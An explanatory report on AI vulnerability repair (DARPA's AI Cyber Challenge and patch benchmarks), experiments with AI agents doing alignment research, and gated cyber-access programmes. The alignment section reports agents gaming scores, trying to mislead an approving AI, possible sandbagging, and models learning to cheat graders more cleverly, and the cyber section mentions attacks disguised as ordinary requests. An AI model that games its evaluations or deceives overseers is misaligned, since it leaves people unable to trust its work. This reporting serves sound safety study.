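Controlled tests can measure how well AI finds and repairs software flaws, because the testers know where the flaws are and can score each repair. The largest such test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Teams built systems that had to work without human help to find and repair flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

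### How the challenge worked

Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the event from the teams' code and the competition database. Some of these researchers had competed in the final and others had organised it, so they are well informed but not independent.

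The organisers' altered copies of 24 real projects, including the network analyser Wireshark and the data-transfer tool curl, contained 63 known flaws. Experts wrote most of these and modelled them on older flaws, so that a language model couldn't just reproduce a published fix. 33 of the flaws could be anywhere in the program, while the other 30 were in recent changes to the code, which is what a system would check if it reviewed each edit before a project accepted it.

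A system proved it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A patch had to stop every such input that any team had found for that flaw, without breaking the program's normal functions. The organisers also checked patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). A patch earned up to six points and a crashing input up to two, because a repair saves a maintainer more work. Teams lost points for being slow or submitting too many wrong answers.

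### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). CyberScoop gave lower percentages, 77% and 61%, because the organisers had at first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 flaws and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). Repair was harder than finding both times, but the ratio rose from about two repairs for every three flaws found to four for every five. These totals count a flaw as found or repaired if any of the seven systems did so, so a company that runs only one should expect worse results.

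Finding flaws may be easier than repairing them, partly because older tools can already do much of it. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws using ordinary fuzzers without a language model. Language models helped most with flaws in recent changes and with flaws that only a carefully constructed input could trigger. Fuzzers can't repair what they find, so repair depends much more on language models.

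The scores also depended on how reliably the systems ran. Building one version of Wireshark took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to two strong systems failing partway through. Another system ran out of memory and stopped working. The teams had already been through three unscored practice rounds, according to the winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only common techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. A low score in the final is therefore poor evidence that a system's AI was weak.

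The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18 of these and 11 patches. All 11 patches were for Java programs, and the six real flaws in C programs went unpatched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems had patched 12, or about half, compared with four-fifths of the planted flaws. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the planted flaws may have been easier to repair than real ones.

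Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that a security firm reproduced 27 issues from the competition before anyone sent them to maintainers, but some turned out to be harmless under the project's own rules. For example, Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any type of error when processing documents, so an input that merely causes an error isn't a security flaw there.

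DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a crashing input, a patch, a judgement on somebody else's report or a correctly linked set of these as a successful task, so $152 isn't the price of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. That includes the cost of finding the flaws and of seven teams searching the same code, but not the two years of work that went into building the systems, for which DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes.

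A competition like this can show that automated repair is technically feasible and roughly what the computing costs. It can't show whether repairs reach users, because a team's work ended when the organisers accepted its patch. Maintainers didn't have to decide whether to adopt the patch, and hospitals didn't have to shut down machines to install it.

### How a wrong patch passes its tests

A computer can check in seconds whether an input crashes a program, but checking a patch is harder because the program also has to keep working properly on every other input. A patch that passes the available tests is called plausible, but it is correct only if it removes the underlying flaw without breaking anything else.

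*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. PHP's `range` function, which makes a list of values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list, because it treated both as text. One possible patch returns an error unless both endpoints are text. This stops the crash and passes all the tests PHP had at the time. But `range` also accepts a number paired with a numeral written as text, such as 9.9 and '0', and the patch would make those calls fail. PHP's developers wrote a different patch that kept those calls working, and added a test to check that they do.

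A patch can also stop a reported crash without fixing the flaw that caused it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which an AI agent tried to repair mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a single list, but a counting error sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. Another part of the program then treated the first argument as the list and crashed. The agent added a check at the place where the crash happened to confirm that the first argument was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls elsewhere could still cause one. And if the first argument was already a list, the program would use its contents as the full set of arguments and give a wrong answer without warning. The developers fixed the flaw by correcting the count in the compiler.

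Wrong patches of this kind are common. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the 63 flaws from the final, along with the crashing inputs. It produced patches for 53 that passed every automatic check, but experts found that 20 of these were wrong. The more accurate finalists got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. They tended to test against several crashing inputs, run a fuzzer on the patched program or have a model criticise the patch. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a similar problem with Linux patches written by GPT-4o, an older model. In a manual check of 31 patches, 14 were judged to prevent the crash but be otherwise wrong.

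Finding these mistakes can cost far more than making the patches. Running the language model for the Claude Code experiment cost about $120, but checking its patches took a person-week of expert work. Without that check, maintainers may wrongly believe they have fixed a flaw and stop looking for it.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Three evaluations from 2026 tested newer models on repair alone. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the Claude Code experiment with ten combinations of commercial agents and models. The team, which had won the challenge, reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in 2025. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% from the best combinations were wrong, as were about 40% from the weakest. The most common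 mistake was changing the program's normal behaviour, followed by treating the symptom instead of the cause.

Le and colleagues tested AI-written patches for 112 historical bugs from 84 projects, judging them by the tests the original developers added when they fixed each bug. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 stopped the known crash in 90% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 61%. The older Sonnet 4.0 scored 78% and 44%, so the newer model did better on both measures, but a large gap between them remained. The developers' tests may be too strict in some cases, since a safe patch can behave differently from what the developers intended.

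PatchBench was designed to be harder. When a program crashes, it can list the functions that were running, and agents often patch one of those, so Shen and colleagues chose 213 tasks in which the correct repair belongs somewhere else. They also moved old flaws into newer code and altered it, because they had found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an existing benchmark closely resembled the published fix. The three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried additional crashing inputs, and to about half when they also checked normal behaviour.

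| Test | Passed simpler check | Passed stricter check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 84% | 52% | Expert review |
| Best agents in early 2026 (Team Atlanta) | About 89% | About 71% | Expert review |
| Opus 4.7 (Le and colleagues) | 90% | 61% | Developers' own tests |
| Three best agents (Shen and colleagues) | Over 97% | About half | More crashing inputs and normal behaviour |

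Only the first two rows use the same flaws, so the table as a whole doesn't show a trend over time. In those two rows, the simpler check also includes the project's existing tests, while in the others it covers only the known crash. In every row, a score based on the simpler check would greatly exaggerate how many flaws the AI repaired.

Spending more on each repair may not help much. In PatchBench, all 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and their results stopped improving well before they reached the spending limit. Team Atlanta had more success asking several agents for a patch and having a model choose the best one. This usually beat the best single agent on the difficult flaws, and three candidates gave most of the benefit.

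Agents in these tests also get better information than a maintainer might have. They start with a real flaw and usually an input that demonstrates it, whereas an ordinary report may misidentify the cause. The software company 1Password tested AI repairs of complex flaws and found that wrong guidance made them much less successful, according to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. Only 26% of the patches fully fixed the flaw without side effects. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* acknowledges criticism that the test's limits, including on cost, may have held the agents back. The 26% is therefore a weak guide to what the best tools can do, but the effect of bad guidance is a reason to check a report before asking an AI system to act on it.

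### What became of the systems

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source. Attackers can therefore use the parts that find flaws, but the parts that write patches are much less useful to them.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven finalists' systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the final. The systems depended on the competition's cloud setup, which no longer existed, and the winning one needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues were promoting their own framework, which lets people run the systems on an ordinary machine and combine parts of them. They have since adapted parts of every finalist's system to it, according to USENIX (2026). The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over the framework in April 2026. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to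 OpenSSF*, says the foundation will help people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers.

DARPA also paid teams to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, and DARPA had awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million available, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

It is unclear how much the competition sped up the arrival of automated repair. By February 2026, the best commercial agents could correctly repair about 45 of the final's 63 flaws with their default settings, slightly more than the 43 that the seven finalists had repaired between them. The comparison favors the commercial agents, because they were given the crashing inputs while the finalists had to find most of their own. But it suggests that general progress in AI would soon have produced much of the same patching ability without the competition. DARPA's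 more lasting contribution may be the shared test flaws, the framework and the teams' contacts with maintainers, which a better model wouldn't automatically provide.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the systems, even with DARPA making introductions. Theori, which finished third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, which finished second, has had more success by working with the US health department on medical devices. It had to build a new system because the software in those devices usually comes as machine code, not the readable source code used in the competition.

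## What experiments show about AI doing alignment research

Alignment research is hard to automate because nobody has a simple way to check whether a powerful AI system will pursue the goals its developers intended, whereas a computer can check whether a repaired program still crashes. But alignment research may be the use of AI that most needs to come early, because developers already use AI to speed up their work on more capable models.

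Suppose a company needs a year to build its next model and a year to learn how to make that model safe. If AI makes the first job five times faster while people do the second at their old speed, the model will be ready after about ten weeks and the safety work after 52. If AI speeds up both jobs equally, they will finish together. This example shows why it matters if AI learns to do safety research later than capability research.

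### A window for using AI on safety

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this problem in *AI for AI safety* as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the other, people improve safety using AI systems that they can safely control, which lets them safely use the next, more capable systems. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. For example, AI could help with restraint by forecasting risks or by helping rival developers verify that each is keeping an agreement to slow down.

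Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the range of capability where AI systems can help a great deal with safety research but can't yet take power from humanity, given the safeguards around them. If developers can manage only a short slowdown, he thinks it may do the most good in this range, because AI systems could do safety work during the extra months. In an earlier pause, humans would do most of the research, and a later pause would mean working with systems capable of taking over.

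He doesn't claim that this window exists. Models could become dangerous before they become useful for safety, or progress could be so fast that the window is brief. He also accepts that people have good reason to distrust a developer that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment.

Some people argue that humans must make radical progress on alignment before using AI to work on it, because an AI system good enough to solve the problem would be unsafe to use until it was aligned. Carlsmith cites the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought in early 2024 that humanity shouldn't attempt the problem until it had found ways to enhance human intelligence. He takes part of this objection seriously, since a power-seeking AI system could sabotage safety research while doing other work well. But he doubts the world would agree to the long pause the alternative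 requires, and thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour without seriously trying to use it.

### Ten failures with a score

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to increase a number. Ordinary experimental science is harder, because people must also judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means. Conceptual research is hardest, because people can often evaluate it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the kinds that people can check with experiments or mathematics.

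Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the kind with a number. They did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI they used as a researcher. The ten failures they chose were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- deception, or stating something the model has internally represented as false
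- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- concealing uncertainty
- jailbreaks, where a cleverly worded request gets a model to do something harmful
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how somebody measures success
- power seeking
- privacy violations
- social bias

For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models, sharing their results as they went. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

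Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each was the share of the remaining gap to 100% good behaviour that a method closed, so going from 60% to 80% scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

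For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that the agents weren't just teaching models to pass particular tests.

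In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full system reduced the failure but didn't eliminate it, closing between 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the result fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once. Agents may do worse on a failure that nobody has written about.

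Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through random variation. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the AI system that approved their plans. None of the methods reported as successes came from these attempts. However, the agents and the system that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, so that system may have missed tricks that the agents did not classify as wrong.

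### Against 28 human researchers

The experiment also included 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then turned each idea into a working method and scored it the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

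Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test an idea, see what went wrong and try again. The agents could, and their result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some of that lead is luck, since the highest of 150 noisy scores will usually be too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. But an idea scored zero if even one benchmark didn't improve, and the people had no chance to find that out and fix it.

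A fairer test would give people the same 48 hours to revise their ideas, but that would be expensive. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Even if experienced people would outperform the agents with more time, agents could be a cheap way to search for promising methods for people to improve.

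The agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human idea. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But this applies only to the choice of method, because people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them.

In a further study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had produced roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, since one model helped make its successor safer. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 had also been trying to improve results on the same simulated conversations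 that produced the final score, so the true gap between the two versions may be wider than the scores suggest.

### Two questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what a good result would be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would any conference submission.

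Researchers at the UK government's AISI contributed one question, about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Only the first is clearly alignment research. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to chips for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a score of 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing very hard to follow.

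The main problem was how the agents responded when an idea failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that this kind of detector offered no advantage. One human reviewer called this reasoning "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

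Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They published most of their materials so others could check their judgement. A second run on the data-table question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. They didn't test newer models such as Opus 5 or Fable 5, so the result may already understate what the best agents can do.

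Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why one went so much better. A more likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after each attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge whether an idea was worth more time. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how many agents shared their findings, so this explanation isn't certain.

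The results are a little worrying for Carlsmith's window. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, at about the time Kirgis and colleagues found that agents couldn't complete an open-ended research project. Together, these suggest that some dangerous skills may arrive before the judgement that the harder parts of alignment research require, although breaking into one company is very far from being able to overpower humanity.

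### The parts that nobody tested

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes direct work on making a particular system more aligned, empirical research through experiments, and conceptual research on what developers should aim for and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues' experiment was mostly direct work, with some empirical research in the search for methods. The personas experiment was empirical research with a much more open design. Neither experiment had an agent do conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for a system much more intelligent than people to be honest with them.

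The experiments also leave out some direct work. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered or that is too rare to measure. Other failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, so testing a single fix could take days. Safety research might then fall behind capability research even if agents did both, because capability researchers would get feedback sooner. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally get.

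Neither experiment involved an agent known to be working against the researchers. The cheating Chen and colleagues found was mostly crude, and they say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A system that deliberately withheld its best ideas would be much harder to catch, because its poor results could look like a lack of ability.

### Why checking is the bottleneck

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, argues that even honest agents could produce dangerously misleading safety research. Before a developer releases a new model, somebody has to combine all the research on it into an estimate of how likely the model is to be pursuing hidden goals. Developers can't measure this directly, because they can't put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to rely on substitutes such as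 honesty tests, and judge how much each one reveals.

Adding up the evidence is difficult too, and the overall conclusion could be disastrously wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose a developer initially sees a 50% chance that a model has hidden goals. Agents then produce ten papers, each with a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 3¹⁰ to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.002%. But if all ten depend on the same untested assumption about how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper would. In that case the odds are only 3 to 1, and the risk is 25%.

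Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of the same model are also likely to share blind spots. An agent may also make mistakes that would never occur to a person. For example, it might write a test for hidden goals and give it a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

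Researchers in other sciences can recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it, but in alignment research the later experiment might be the release of a dangerous model.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating experimental science, and that much alignment research is close enough to it for AI to help. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to check the more conceptual work that remains. He also expects companies to spend heavily on the checking problem, because they will need to solve it to automate fields such as biology. But he admits that they might solve it too late, and that a mistake in a safety assessment could do far more harm than a failed training run.

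The disagreement is largely about whether success on tasks people can check will carry over to tasks they can't. One way to find out would be to use problems whose answers are unavailable to the agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research finished after the model's training data ends, or questions that an expert can answer but a non-expert can't. If non-experts with AI help reliably reached the expert's answer, that would be some reason to trust the same method when there is no expert to ask.

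### Data, graders, grants and computing power

More benchmarks would widen the range of alignment work that agents can do. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good research to train on. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people who want AI to improve as quickly at safety research as at capability research should build more safety research benchmarks. Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, and suggest building a system that could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. frmsaul acknowledges that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

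AI graders might help evaluate research that has no numerical measure of success. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the reviewing agent never recommended accepting either paper, and it noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. But since both papers were bad, a grader that rejected everything would have looked just as good. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight.

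Even a grader that works well as an occasional check could become less reliable if developers train models to satisfy it. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback, gave a series of lectures on AI risk in 2026. According to the host's summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

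Governments and companies have also funded alignment research. AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, in July 2025, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The fund has offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the fund had passed £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries. These figures don't show how much the funding sped up the research.

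The project also includes £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The credits should pay for many experiments if each needs half an hour on one chip, as Chen and colleagues' did. They would pay for far fewer experiments on failures that take days of work to appear.

Companies have far more to spend. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, though this covers much more than alignment research. If Nielsen is right that companies have commercial reasons to do alignment work, outside funders could let companies fix failures that annoy or endanger customers, such as sycophancy and prompt injection. The funders could then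 pay for conceptual research and independent tests of whether anyone can trust an AI system's safety assessment.

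## How developers gave cyber defenders early access

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected network defenders access to AI hacking abilities that the companies withheld from the public. This is an example of selective diffusion, which requires someone to decide who counts as a defender and to keep everyone else out.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had already outlined how this could work. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the strategy "differential access" and describes three grades of it:

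- Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens them to everyone and encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls distribution and serves some defenders first.
- Deny by Default is for the riskiest capabilities. The developer refuses most people and admits only some defenders.

The right grade depends on what the model can do and on the defenders' roles and skills. A tool that explains security alerts might belong in the first grade, while one that builds working attacks on power stations might belong in the third. Even under the strictest grade, IAPS wants defenders to have access so that they can prepare for attackers who get similar tools later.

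### A small group chosen by Anthropic

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It said that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

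Giving a few software makers early access can protect a lot of people. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital that installs the update is safer even if nobody there has heard of Glasswing. But Microsoft can't correct the hospital's own settings or replace its old equipment.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150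 more organizations* (2026).

This rule favours organisations whose failure would hurt the most people at once, so it leaves out a town's water utility or a single clinic. Glasswing has roughly 200 members, but Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### From invitation to application

Anthropic also set up a Cyber Verification Program for people whose legitimate work its public models blocked. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes an early case in which the model blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved his application within three hours. The newsletter guessed that published work and ties to a known organisation helped applicants get approved.

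Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first had one level of access and didn't include Mythos. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged it with Glasswing and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members moved to the top tier. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that conservative safeguards on the public models block most cyber work because it can help attackers as well as defenders.

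Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times per tier. The tiers' rules in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the test results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

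| | No approval | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | – | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | – | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | – | Two days | Two weeks, but taking longer | None |
| Trials blocked | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Tested without safeguards |
| Trials completed | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 67.6% |

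Defense Access covers work such as investigating a break-in, taking malware apart and confirming that a reported flaw is real. An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the work. An organisation supplies its registration details and attests that it uses basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

Red Team Access also allows simulated attacks by testers who have the system owner's permission. An in-house team must document its security programme, name its leader, and provide evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

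The results suggest that the safeguards distinguish between the public and the first two tiers, though the test had only ten challenges and Anthropic ran it. The safeguards may still fail to stop somebody who disguises an attack as a series of ordinary requests. Much also depends on vetting, because the model did as well with Red Team Access as with no safeguards. The filters would therefore do little to stop an approved tester who turned criminal. Anthropic still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, and normally keeps records of approved users' activity to look for misuse.

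Public users can still ask the models to review code, look for flaws in source code they own, sort security alerts and patch known problems. Anthropic mainly withholds the ability to confirm flaws by exploiting them, analyse malware and simulate attacks. A small software company can therefore do a good deal of defensive work without applying.

### OpenAI's broader programme

OpenAI admitted more defenders from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave vetted companies and independent professionals different levels of access to models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration", according to a Lawfare article by the researchers who wrote the IAPS blueprint.

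OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, and OpenAI decides who gets into each. The Blue tier lets verified defenders use OpenAI's main models for common defensive work. The Red tier gives approved organisations specialised cyber models, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more sensitive tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

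By early September, thousands of people in 2,000 "approved organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One organisation may have several workspaces, so there could be fewer than 2,000 organisations. Like most figures about these programmes, this one comes from the developer and has not been independently verified.

In late August, OpenAI and more than 150 organisations in technology, finance, infrastructure and security called for collective action during the "defender's window", OpenAI's term for defenders' head start. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders who lack money and staff. It gave priority to American water and electricity utilities, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, and planned to extend the offer to other countries.

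Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI sets their prices, so supplying them may cost it much less than $1 billion, and some recipients may later become paying customers. The credit also can't pay for what many small utilities need most, such as an engineer to install fixes or a replacement for a controller that no longer gets updates. OpenAI has also promised training and technical support, including a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares information about threats with American public bodies.

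OpenAI wanted defenders to use the whole $1 billion in credit within six months, or about $167 million a month. In November, OpenAI was still inviting organisations to register their interest on its *Daybreak* page, which did not show how much of the credit they had used. The page listed $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security across 65 projects, but did not indicate whether this was part of the $1 billion.

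OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a month, which gives some idea of the demand from a large organisation. The figure measures how much NATO uses the models, not how well they protect it, since a model can read the same program many times without finding anything. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that the head of NATO's communications agency said it would study its token use to control costs and compare competing products.

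OpenAI changed the programme again in November. It gave a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers first, and added identity checks and monitoring. OpenAI's public flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refuses more often and, according to OpenAI, does worse on most cyber tasks even when it doesn't refuse.

The company also introduced two products meant to fit into defenders' existing work. Daybreak Red Team attacks a customer's web application to confirm flaws, then checks whether a patch stops the attack. Defense Factory investigates reports from the customer's existing security tools and prepares repairs, which engineers review before adding them to the program. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes both as early versions.

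### The government's part

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day Glasswing expanded. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The three agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

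The law firm Skadden explains in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any power to license or pre-approve models, so a developer can refuse. Thirty days is short compared with the months that Glasswing members had. In that time, an agency could test a model and warn others, but it could hardly repair thousands of old systems.

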